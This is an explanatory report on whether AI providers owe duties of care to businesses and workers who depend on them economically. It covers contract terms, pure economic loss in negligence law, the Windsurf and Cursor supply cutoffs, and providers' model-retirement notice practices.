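# Economic dependence on AI providers, and whether it should create duties of care

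## Who depends on AI providers, and what a duty of care would mean

Firms and workers are economically dependent on an AI provider when they draw a large share of their income through it and could not replace it quickly or cheaply. AI providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run AI models and sell access to them. Other firms build products on that access, and people in many countries earn money by producing the data used to train the models. A provider can raise its prices, shut down a model, close an account or stop handing out work. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether it then owes the people harmed by such a decision anything beyond what it promised them in a contract.

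*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents the industry as a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors, with links drawn from more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Cen and colleagues call an actor upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient downstream. Data workers are far upstream of the model providers, and application makers are downstream. Cen and colleagues argue that dependencies create power, because whoever controls a scarce input can set the terms for those who need it. But power need not run in the same direction as supply. A data worker supplies the provider and an application firm buys from it, yet both may need the provider far more than it needs them. The map leaves out most individuals because its unit is the organisation.

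### Three dependents

A downstream business is a firm whose product runs on a provider's model. Its software connects to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs exchange requests and responses. For example, a company that sells summaries of medical letters might send each letter to a model and show the doctor the text it returns. When the provider shuts off access to the API, the product stops working that day.

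A sole builder makes a small product inside the provider's service and finds customers through the provider's store. OpenAI, for instance, lets users build and share customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. The builder relies on the company for both the model and the store. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, allow the company to remove any GPT at any time, for any reason, without telling its builder.

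A data worker labels data, writes examples or rates answers to help train AI models, often for a fee per task. The employer or client is often an intermediary that sells the finished data to AI companies. When the tasks run out, the data worker loses wages, whereas the other two lose a supplier.

### Heavy use and economic dependence

Many firms use one AI provider heavily without depending on it in a way that should concern a court or legislature. Three measures help distinguish such dependence from heavy use: the share of a firm's income that passes through the provider, the time and cost of replacing it, and the firm's ability to bargain with it.

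Share of income is the easiest measure of dependence to observe, though it can mislead on its own. For a data worker, it is the fraction of earnings that comes from one platform. For a business, it is the revenue that would stop if the provider disappeared, which may be very large even if the provider's bill is small. Some countries already use a similar test to identify dependent contractors, self-employed people who rely so heavily on one client that the law gives them some of an employee's protection.

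A hypothetical six-person firm sells estate agents a tool for writing property descriptions. It earns €900,000 a year, all from a product built on one provider's model, for which it pays €30,000. The software only sends the model a short set of instructions and the details of a house, and the firm keeps 300 old descriptions, with the agents' ratings, to test any new model against. One engineer could change the model's name in the code, adjust the instructions, rerun the tests and move to a competitor within three days, for perhaps €4,000. The firm scores the maximum on share of income but very low on the cost of replacement, so it is a heavy user but not a very dependent one. If it had instead spent eight months training a customised model that it could not move off the provider's platform, its income and customers would be the same, but with only two months' cash in the bank, losing access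 could put it out of business.

Evidence from real software suggests that both versions of this firm exist. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the changes developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shut a model down. Applications that only sent instructions to a model, about four in five of the total, needed a median of six added lines of code. Agent applications, in which the model operates other tools, needed 63, and applications that look up documents before answering needed 155. Applications built on a fine-tuned model, one that the developer has trained further on its own examples, needed a median of 693 lines across 14 files, because the extra training does not carry over to a new base model. This last figure rests on only 62 cases.

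Counting lines of code understates the work of adapting prompts. A prompt, the text that instructs a model, tends to suit the model it was written for, so a fair comparison requires adapting it to each candidate before testing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, describes this process, along with checks on quality, cost and regional speed. Kim's figures also mostly concern moves from one model to its successor at the same company. Among the developers who named their new model, only 8% had switched providers, so the study is better evidence on the work of replacing a model than on the work of replacing a provider.

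Large companies also seem to stay with their providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already had. Satisfied customers stay too, so these figures don't prove lock-in. Enterprises also tend to add providers without dropping any, and a firm with two working suppliers depends less on each. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), developers who buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, commonly use several models at once. Enterprises probably switch more slowly once they have validated a deployment.

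Prices are ambiguous evidence for the same reason. On OpenRouter between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their owners can run or license, handled roughly 80% of the traffic at an average of $1.86 per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. Open models, which anyone may download, cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the wish to avoid migration costs. But switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so it is a poor place to measure how much more customers pay when they are locked in, and some buyers presumably paid more because they wanted the better model.

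Competition among providers helps only those who can switch. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) found thousands of models on the market, with model developers repeatedly overtaking one another. (The think tank CERRE ran the project, with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.) Meyers and Bourreau also note that a developer who fine-tunes a model with a cloud company's proprietary tools may get access only to the model's outputs, never to the model itself. That developer would gain little from competition among providers.

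Bargaining power matters because a firm that expects to be stuck with a provider can ask beforehand for a longer contract or a fixed price. Large enterprises negotiate their own contracts, but smaller customers mostly accept the terms on the website. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes shrinking choice in both selecting AI services and negotiating over them, with some providers using opaque or non-negotiable terms to disclaim responsibility. Weak bargaining power is tolerable for the property firm in its first version, since it can leave, but in its second version the firm is open to hold-up, in which the provider uses the firm's sunk investment to force worse terms on it.

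### The default position: the contract decides

Unless a special rule applies, the contract determines how the relationship ends, and either side may usually end it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, a customer may leave at any time by giving notice. Anthropic may end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to supply the customer. It may also suspend access, for example over a security risk, a suspected breach of its usage rules or a material increase in the cost of supply. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension but accepts no liability for resulting losses. New prices and terms can take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them.

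OpenAI has used a different model for business and API customers. Under its services agreement dated 1 May 2025, the contract runs for an agreed period. Either party may end it early if the other goes out of business, becomes insolvent, or commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within thirty days, but there is no general right to leave early. This protects the customer's account better than Anthropic's standard terms do. The customer has less protection against changes to the service or its price. Changes to published prices apply after fourteen days, and if an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer's remedy is to terminate.

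Both contracts exclude lost profits and generally cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a wrongful cut-off destroyed the property firm's business, which earns €900,000, the firm could recover at most €30,000, and nothing for lost sales.

### What a duty of care is in law

Negligence law lets a person sue over carelessly caused harm without relying on a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the loss. The plain-language summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods Inc.* (2020) explains a duty of care as a duty to act reasonably to avoid hurting people who are close to the person owing it. "Close" here describes a relationship, which a contract can help to prove. A driver owes this duty to other road users, for example, but nobody owes it to everyone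 for every kind of harm.

In common-law countries, the duty of care seldom covers "purely economic" loss, which is financial loss without accompanying injury or property damage. A claimant generally cannot recover such a loss in negligence. For example, a restaurant can sue in negligence if a supplier's carelessness burns down its kitchen, but if it only loses trade because the supplier carelessly stopped delivering, it can normally sue only under its contract.

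In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022, text on FindLaw), the California Supreme Court gave two reasons for limiting negligence claims over purely financial loss. One is that a single careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money, so liability could be unlimited too. The other is respect for contracts, since there would be little point in negotiating terms if a disappointed party could sue in negligence whenever the contract gave it nothing. Kwang Sheen had asked the bank to modify two loans secured on his house and, by his account, never got a decision. The bank sold one of the loans, and its new owner later foreclosed on the house. The court held that the bank had no duty in negligence to process his applications and reply to them with care. The state legislature had required lenders to acknowledge such applications in writing and give reasons for refusing them, but only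 for first mortgages, and Sheen's were a second and a third.

Canada's Maple Leaf Foods case is closer to the position of a downstream business. Owners of Mr. Sub sandwich shops had agreed with their franchisor to buy most of their sandwich meats from Maple Leaf Foods. In 2008 the company recalled meat over a listeria outbreak, and for about two months the shops had no permission to buy elsewhere, though they could have asked for it. They sued the supplier for lost profits, and the court ruled against them by five votes to four. The majority held that the company's duty to protect customers from illness did not extend to the shops' business interests. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for the four dissenters, would have found a duty in negligence because Maple Leaf was the exclusive supplier. The law firm Torys, in *Recoverable losses in tort* (2021), concluded that contract remains the main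 way to allocate economic risk.

*Supreme Court of Canada Revisits Pure Economic Loss* lists three exceptions that Canadian courts accept: careless misstatement or careless performance of a service, the supply of shoddy goods or structures, and some losses that follow from damage to another person's property. The Californian court likewise left open claims over careless misstatements and broken promises. A provider that carelessly gave a customer a false shutdown date might therefore face a claim, but the claim would rest on the false statement, and the customer's dependence would not strengthen it.

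Californian law governs Anthropic's standard contracts with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and their limits on liability expressly cover negligence. A duty to dependent firms or workers would therefore have to come from a contract that promises it, a statute such as a labour or platform law, or competition law, which in some countries limits a powerful firm's freedom to cut off those who rely on it.

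### Notice, stability and appeal

In debates about AI providers, "duty of care" has a broader meaning than in negligence law. It covers any obligation to take reasonable steps to protect those who depend on a provider from avoidable harm. Three such obligations come up repeatedly.

Notice means telling people, before access or work ends or terms change, what will happen and when. How useful notice is depends on how long replacement takes. Thirty days' notice would be ample for the property firm if it could move in three days, but nearly useless if it had to repeat eight months of training.

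Stability means keeping a service or its terms unchanged for a time. A provider might promise to keep a model running until a certain date, or a platform might promise to hold its rate per task for the length of a project. A company that doubles its price after a month's warning has given notice but not stability. Stability is a greater burden on the provider than notice, because the provider must keep supplying something it would rather change.

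Appeal means that the person affected can have a decision reviewed by somebody with the power to reverse it, which in practice requires knowing the reasons for it. It suits decisions about a particular customer or worker, such as the removal of a GPT or the deactivation (closing or suspension) of a worker's platform account. It helps less when a provider retires a model for everybody. Ordinary dispute clauses are a poor substitute for appeal. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer must attempt an informal settlement for 45 days before starting arbitration, but Anthropic can end the contract in 30 days. Unless a court issues an urgent order, the customer may lose access before an arbitrator hears the case.

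## Windsurf and Cursor: losing a model supplier because of a new owner

When a provider shuts down an old model, every customer loses it at once, but a provider can also stop selling to just one customer. Anthropic did this to Windsurf in June 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would do the same to Cursor. Both providers objected to the company that was buying, or had just bought, their customer.

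Windsurf and Cursor are code editors that let software developers hand some of the work to an AI model. The developer chooses among models from several providers and pays the maker of the editor, which pays the providers. Both makers are therefore downstream businesses, and developers depend on them in turn. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, so each provider was competing with the customer it moved to cut off.

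### Windsurf, June and July 2025

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, recommended Anthropic's Claude models, among others, to its users. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and within days Anthropic withdrew almost all the Claude 3.x capacity it was selling to the company (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

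Windsurf's account appears in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, later bought Windsurf. Windsurf wrote that it had received less than a week's notice, had told Anthropic it wanted to keep Claude as a recommended model, and had always been willing to pay. It warned that Anthropic's conduct would also harm others in the industry.

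Windsurf already bought some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models on their own computers and sell access to them, but it could not buy enough in a few days to serve everyone. It therefore removed direct access to the Claude 3.x models for users on the free plan and those trying out the paid one. Paying users kept access, but Windsurf warned them of possible shortages while new capacity came online. It also cut the rate it charged for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, by a quarter to shift some demand away from Claude.

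Free users could still reach Claude through "bring your own key". The user opens an account with the provider, receives an API key (a secret code that identifies the account to bill) and pastes it into the editor. The user's requests then run under their own contract with the provider, so a dispute between the provider and the editor's maker no longer affects them. Even before the cut, Windsurf's users could reach Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, only this way, because Anthropic had withheld it from its direct supply to Windsurf.

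Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said at a conference that week that the main reason for the decision was Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI. Anthropic wanted lasting partnerships, he said, and "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which new infrastructure from Amazon would ease.

Later events fit the first explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf in July 2025, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, every paying Windsurf user had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, while free users still needed their own keys. Amazon's new capacity could have arrived in the same weeks, so the timing is not conclusive, but Kaplan had put the ownership question first.

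### The right to cancel after a sale

A company normally keeps its contracts when it is sold, because the company that signed them still exists. A supplier that dislikes the new owner has to keep supplying the company unless their contract lets the supplier cancel. A change-of-control clause lets the supplier do so when somebody buys the company, usually within a limited time after the sale.

Suppliers have good reasons to want a change-of-control clause. A provider may have agreed to low prices, early access to new models or light supervision because it trusted the people running the customer, and a sale can suddenly give those terms to a rival. The clause lowers the price the customer's owners can get for the firm, because any buyer has to allow for the loss of a supplier. It also gives the supplier some influence over who can buy. The time limit helps the customer, which can rely on the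 contract again once the window closes, but it forces the supplier to decide before it has seen how the new owner behaves.

Anthropic hardly needs a special right to cancel after a customer is sold, since its standard terms already let it leave without giving a reason. OpenAI's standard business agreement gives it less freedom to leave, so such a right is more useful to OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor Windsurf said publicly which contract term Anthropic had relied on.

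### Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had been buying models from OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, moved to acquire it. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. In April it obtained the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX was going ahead with the purchase and would pay entirely in its own shares. The companies completed the deal on 14 August.

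Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed stopping supply on 12 November, 76 days away. It published its reasons the same day in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The custom agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited window to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor would keep access to existing models until supply stopped, but would not get future ones, including a forthcoming model called Astra.

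OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and it gave two examples. It said Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. It also cited Musk's admission under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to gain part of its ability without seeing its inner workings.

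Cursor would be a rich source for anyone who wanted to do that. Its users used OpenAI's models all day to write, correct and review code, and its new owner was also building a competing model. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, described this risk in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), and pointed out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI acted on what it feared from the new owner, and its evidence came from other companies in the same group.

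Cursor's users would still have had limited access to OpenAI's models through their own API keys. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists the features this would exclude: autocomplete, automatic choice of model, background agents, scheduled automations, and Cursor's command-line and programming interfaces. Chat and ordinary agent requests would still work. Users would pay OpenAI separately, since a ChatGPT subscription does not include API use. They could also install OpenAI's own Codex extension in Cursor instead of using Cursor's AI features. Both options had the advantage for OpenAI of a direct contract with each user, which, as IDC noted, makes misuse easier to trace.

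The reactions came within hours. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and by then an executive at SpaceX, said the two companies were talking. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The cutoff never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when 12 November arrived. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the editor Grok Build that week. The editor kept OpenAI's models and gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that in return there would be stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but its announcement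 did not explain what those protections were. It also credited technical progress by both companies' teams. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) likewise described the deal as a reversal of the August plan.

### How much Cursor needed OpenAI

On the night of the notice, Truell posted that OpenAI's models "serve about 5% of Cursor user traffic" (reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*), a figure that most later coverage repeated. He had an obvious interest in making the loss look small. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, replied that token volume does not measure revenue or value and asked him to show how he had arrived at the number.

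Other figures cast doubt on the 5%. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026) cites a report by WIRED's Maxwell Zeff that Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and that by spring OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $1 billion in annualised revenue. If all traffic cost the same, a 5% share costing $1 billion would put Cursor's yearly bill for models at $20 billion, but Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Cursor's annualised revenue at $4 billion.

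Both numbers could still be accurate. OpenAI's share may have dropped between spring and late August, since Cursor began offering a Grok model in July that it had developed jointly with SpaceX. OpenAI's models may have handled the longest and most expensive jobs. Or Truell may have counted requests, in which case thousands of tiny autocomplete suggestions would far outnumber a few long tasks. In any case, share of traffic is a poor measure of economic dependence. The important figure is how much of its income Cursor would have lost without OpenAI's models, and neither company has published anything that shows it.

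OpenAI's dependence on Cursor is easier to estimate. 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026), a Chinese account of the same WIRED report, gives OpenAI's annualised revenue as more than $40 billion, so Cursor's share would be about 2.5%. OpenAI could survive losing that revenue, but it was preparing to go public the following year and wanted to show investors a steady business.

### What the notice was worth

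Windsurf's problem was mostly short notice. It wrote that it could not get enough capacity from other hosts "given the length of notice", which suggests that with a month or two it might have moved to the same Claude models on other companies' machines with little disruption to its users. That assumes the other hosts had spare capacity and that Anthropic would have let Windsurf use Claude through them. Gemini was available immediately, but a different model is an imperfect substitute when users chose the tool partly for its model. The Decoder observed that developers generally regarded Anthropic as the leader in coding at the time, even though the companies' best models were close in quality.

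Cursor had more than ten times as much notice as Windsurf and needed it less, because it ran Claude, Gemini and Grok alongside its own models and Anthropic offered it extra capacity the same day. The longer notice came partly from the contract and partly from OpenAI's choice. OpenAI said it had set the cancellation for the latest date it could, and the contract would apparently have allowed an earlier one.

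Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf and Cursor is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy the editor, but when another rival bought Cursor in 2026, Anthropic promised to supply it with more. IDC suggested that Anthropic did not want to lose its access to SpaceX's computing capacity. That is an analyst's inference, and Anthropic might instead have seen xAI as a lesser threat than OpenAI, or had more capacity to sell than a year earlier. If IDC is right, a customer's protection depended on what its new owner could offer Anthropic in return.

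### Who bore the disruption

Windsurf's free users lost the most, and most companies would ration the same way. But Windsurf also gave up revenue by discounting Gemini, and some paying users presumably ran into the shortages it had warned them about. The user who switched to a personal key had to pay a bill that Windsurf had previously covered.

Cursor kept its existing OpenAI models, so the disruption came from uncertainty and preparation. From 28 August, teams that relied on background agents running OpenAI's models had to plan for a November cutoff, and a personal key would not have kept those agents running. Any team that rebuilt its work around another provider in those months did so for a cutoff that never happened. Cursor also could not offer Astra until December, a loss for a product that competes by giving developers a choice of the newest models.

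For both firms, the newest model was the first to become unavailable. A provider can withhold new models while leaving the existing ones running, and the customer's product then slowly falls behind its competitors'. A duty of notice would not help, because the customer keeps the access it already has. A duty of stability would help only if it covered models that did not exist when the customer signed, and a provider could reasonably object that nobody is entitled to a product the provider has not yet released.

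### Reasons and remedies

Kaplan objected to who the buyer was, and Windsurf could have done nothing about that except call off its own sale. OpenAI objected that it could not trust the buyer to follow its rules. A customer can try to resolve that problem, for example by accepting limits on what it does with the outputs, and the December agreement appears to rest on arrangements of this kind. How a provider words its objection can therefore determine whether there is anything to negotiate.

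The words may also hide a commercial motive. IDC argued that OpenAI's withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading rival that offered the same models, and The Decoder read Anthropic's move as a way to keep Claude from a future competitor. The December agreement is some evidence against this motive in OpenAI's case, since a company that mainly wanted to weaken a rival product would be unlikely to supply it with Astra. But a billion dollars a year is also a strong reason to resume negotiations, so either explanation could account for the agreement.

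Neither customer could appeal to an independent body with the power to reverse the decision. Windsurf published its complaint, and Truell posted his on X, where millions of people saw it, but neither statement probably caused the outcome. Claude returned to Windsurf after the company's ownership situation had changed, and OpenAI's models stayed in Cursor after the two companies had negotiated for three months. Formal dispute procedures would have been too slow to help Windsurf, since its direct access came back in about 42 days, slightly less than the settlement period that Anthropic's current standard terms require before arbitration.

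A reviewer with real authority could have asked Anthropic why it cut supply because of a press report, when waiting until the sale closed would have done it little harm. Anthropic might have answered that its capacity was scarce and that it would rather give it to customers who would still be there in a year. A reviewer could have accepted that and still required a few more weeks of supply. OpenAI's case would have been harder to judge, because it depended on whether technical safeguards could stop SpaceX from training on the outputs, and the companies' engineers needed months to satisfy themselves on that point.

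### Whether a small firm could have obtained the December agreement

The property firm from the previous section almost certainly could not have resolved such a dispute by the same means. Cursor was worth more than $1 billion a year to OpenAI. The firm's yearly bill of €30,000 is roughly one thirty-thousandth of that, and a few meetings between lawyers and engineers about special safeguards would cost the provider more than the account brings in. Cursor's new owner, which stock markets valued at $2.64 trillion in June, caused the dispute but also supplied much of the bargaining power that ended it. Cursor also had a second provider publicly offering to fill the gap.

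Windsurf got less than a week's notice, even though OpenAI was reportedly ready to pay $3 billion for it. The Windsurf and Cursor cases involve different providers, contracts and years, so they cannot prove that size made the difference, but they give small firms little reason for optimism. Popular AI likewise thought that a dispute Cursor could withstand might do far more damage to a smaller product.

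A small firm is in some ways safer from losing its model supplier after a sale. It produces too few outputs to be of much use for distillation, and a provider with very many customers may never notice that one of them has a new owner. OpenAI's standard agreement may also protect the firm's access better than Cursor's custom contract did, at least until the agreed period ends. But if the provider objects, a small firm has nothing to offer that would change the provider's decision.

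Letting customers supply their own API keys requires no bargaining. Windsurf and Cursor could both fall back on this because their customers are software developers, who know what an API key is and often already have one. The property firm sells to estate agents. Few of them would open an account with an AI provider, set a spending limit and paste a key into a settings page to keep writing descriptions of houses, and most would cancel instead.

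The firm could try to negotiate the clause before signing, for instance by limiting the right to cancel to purchases by named competitors or by asking for a minimum notice period after a sale, but a provider that offers its terms on a website doesn't have to agree. European law on switching between cloud services does not fill the gap. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that it protects only customers who choose to leave a provider, not those the provider drops. French law already requires notice when a firm ends an established commercial relationship. A general legal minimum of this kind would have changed little for Cursor but could have spared Windsurf much of its rush to find capacity. It would give the property firm time to find another model but would not let it keep the one it had.

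## Model retirements: how much notice providers give and what a forced move costs

Almost every business that builds on an AI model will eventually have to leave it because the provider is shutting it down for everyone. Few will lose a supplier over a takeover, as Windsurf did and Cursor nearly did. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations*, a public list it was still updating in late November 2026, that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces customers who value a particular model to move, and that researchers lose models they were studying. It has promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to offer old models again, but has set no date.

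### From announcement to shutdown

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's running list of retirements, calls a model "legacy" once it no longer receives updates. OpenAI uses the label to warn developers that it will probably retire the model. The model becomes "deprecated" on the day OpenAI announces its retirement, with a shutdown date and usually a recommended replacement. It keeps working until that date, so the notice period runs from deprecation to shutdown.

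Other companies use the same words differently. Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and others through its cloud service, Azure. It calls a model deprecated twelve months after launch, when it closes the model to new customers, and normally shuts it down six months later. But in the software interface that lists each model's status, "Deprecated" means the model has already stopped working. Google announced on 8 October 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash were deprecated, and began sending requests for them to newer models the same day.

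After a shutdown, requests to the old model may fail, as they do at Anthropic, and the product visibly breaks. Or the provider may redirect the requests to a newer model and charge the newer model's price, which keeps the product running on a model the customer may not have tested. Microsoft does this by default for its standard deployments. Customers can turn off the automatic upgrade, but then the product stops working on the retirement date.

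Providers can also restrict access long before a shutdown. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, the developer c-endo reported an error from Gemini 2.5 Pro in a newly created project, while Google's documentation still gave a shutdown date of 16 October 2026 and mentioned no restriction on new users. Microsoft sets access to deprecated models separately for each subscription, so a new subscription does not get access to a deprecated model that the same organisation already uses elsewhere. Kilo (2026), a company that sells a coding tool, reports that holders of personal ChatGPT accounts could no longer create new GPTs from 16 August 2026. Existing GPTs still run, so a sole builder can keep selling a current product but cannot make a new one.

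### Why a replacement can break a working product

Changing the name of the model takes one line of code, but the new model behaves differently. baeke.info (2026), a site that summarises technical news, lists changes such as answers in a different format, longer and more cautious summaries, missing fields in the structured data that other software reads, and tools called in a different order. These changes can happen without causing an error, so the firm's monitoring misses them and its customers notice first. If the property firm's software reads the number of bedrooms from a separate field and the new model sometimes leaves that field out, some listings will go online without that number.

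Other changes do cause errors. Developers have long used a setting called temperature to control how varied a model's answers are. Anthropic removed it and two related settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's own notes, lists similar changes for customers leaving Gemini 2.5. The newer Gemini models do not accept "prefilled" turns, in which the developer writes the opening words of the model's answer, often to control its format.

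Customers who fine-tuned a model lose the most. OpenAI scheduled its fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and recommended ordinary base models as replacements. Customers would have to repeat the extra training, but OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The property firm that spent eight months customising a model would have to start again with another company or do without. Microsoft gives fine-tuned models more time. It moved standard deployments of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 but plans to keep customers' fine-tuned copies of that version running until 1 October 2027.

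A forced move can raise or lower the cost of running a product. In late 2025 GPT-5.1 cost half as much as GPT-4o for input text and the same for output. Google will redirect Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December 2026. The price per token will stay the same, but Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens to reason through difficult tasks, which would raise the bill and slow the answers. Sometimes the provider recommends no replacement, as when OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would end its Sora 2 video models and the API that served them on 24 September 2026.

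### Notice promised and notice given

OpenAI and Anthropic state minimum notice periods for the models they have fully released, though OpenAI makes an exception where safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Google advises developers to run most production applications on a specific stable model, but it promises notice only for preview models and for names such as "gemini-flash-latest", which always point to the newest version. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* describes how the company would replace eight models, but promises no minimum notice for future retirements. xAI's *Release Notes* list a later retirement.

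| Company | Minimum notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Nine audio, real-time and transcription models, 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027: 184 days. Older GPT-5 and o3 models: 183 days. Several chat and coding variants: 92 days |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 3 (2025): 189 days. Claude Opus 4.1 (2026): 61 days. Claude Opus 4.5, ending 22 January 2027: 60 days |
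| Google | 2 weeks for previews; no stated minimum for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash: 29 days. Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash: none |
| xAI | No stated minimum | Eight models in May 2026: 9 or 10 days, going by customers' reports. One image model in November 2026: 61 days |
| Microsoft (cloud reseller) | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Sets the retirement date at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions |

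OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have kept to their minimum notice periods, but those minimums also seem to have become the usual notice. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for several models in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days in each of its six announcements between December 2025 and November 2026. It does offer some stability by publishing an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, should remain available until at least 9 November 2027. A firm that adopts a model long after its release gets less time, and Anthropic labels the dates tentative.

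Google's record is much less predictable. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished product on 13 August 2026 and redirected customers to a newer model 56 days later, with no advance warning in its release notes. It gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although it promises two weeks for previews. Requests for that model also went to a newer one, so customers' products presumably kept working in both cases, but customers had little or no time to test the successor.

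Customers who buy a model through a reseller may lose access later or earlier than the provider's own customers. In *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, Oracle gave its cloud customers until 15 August 2026 to leave Grok 4, three months longer than xAI gave its own. According to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026), the company planned to keep Claude Sonnet 3.7 until 28 April, more than two months after Anthropic retired it. But Snowflake dropped OpenAI's o4-mini in April, half a year before OpenAI's own date. Resellers' customers may also have to find the date themselves, because Anthropic emails retirement notices only to users of its own API.

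When a model's maker gives short notice, such as two weeks, Databricks, another reseller, redirects requests to the replacement model so that customers have thirty days before requests fail. It does this only when the replacement costs the same and accepts the same requests. Many of Google's and xAI's redirects would not meet these conditions.

### Checking xAI's nine days

*Your LLM provider will deprecate your model* (Model Radar, 2026) reports that xAI emailed its customers around 6 May 2026 to announce that it would retire eight models on 15 May, which gave them about nine days' notice. Model Radar runs a free service that tracks such deadlines, so it had a reason to make the case look dramatic.

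A separate account by the software developer Simon Willison roughly confirms it. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, written on 7 May, Willison (2026) says the notice came the night before an Anthropic event on 6 May. That would make it ten days, though he loosely calls it two weeks. xAI's retirement page doesn't give the date of notice, so the best estimate is nine or ten days, far less than Anthropic's 60.

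Willison quoted the angry developer of SpeechMap, who had chosen Grok 4.1 Fast in March and had just spent time and money moving to it. The developer complained that xAI offered no other model as fast and cheap, and promised never to depend on the company's products again.

xAI also gave customers contradictory information. Its email warned that requests to the old models "will no longer work". On its website it promised to redirect them to a newer model, Grok 4.3 in most cases, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A customer who believed the email had to rush a migration to avoid an outage. One who believed the website could wait, but risked the "unexpected cost increases" that xAI itself warned about.

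Willison also asked whether xAI had been running the retired models in Colossus 1, the data centre whose capacity Anthropic said the next day it would lease. That would explain the hurry, but Willison offered no evidence for it.

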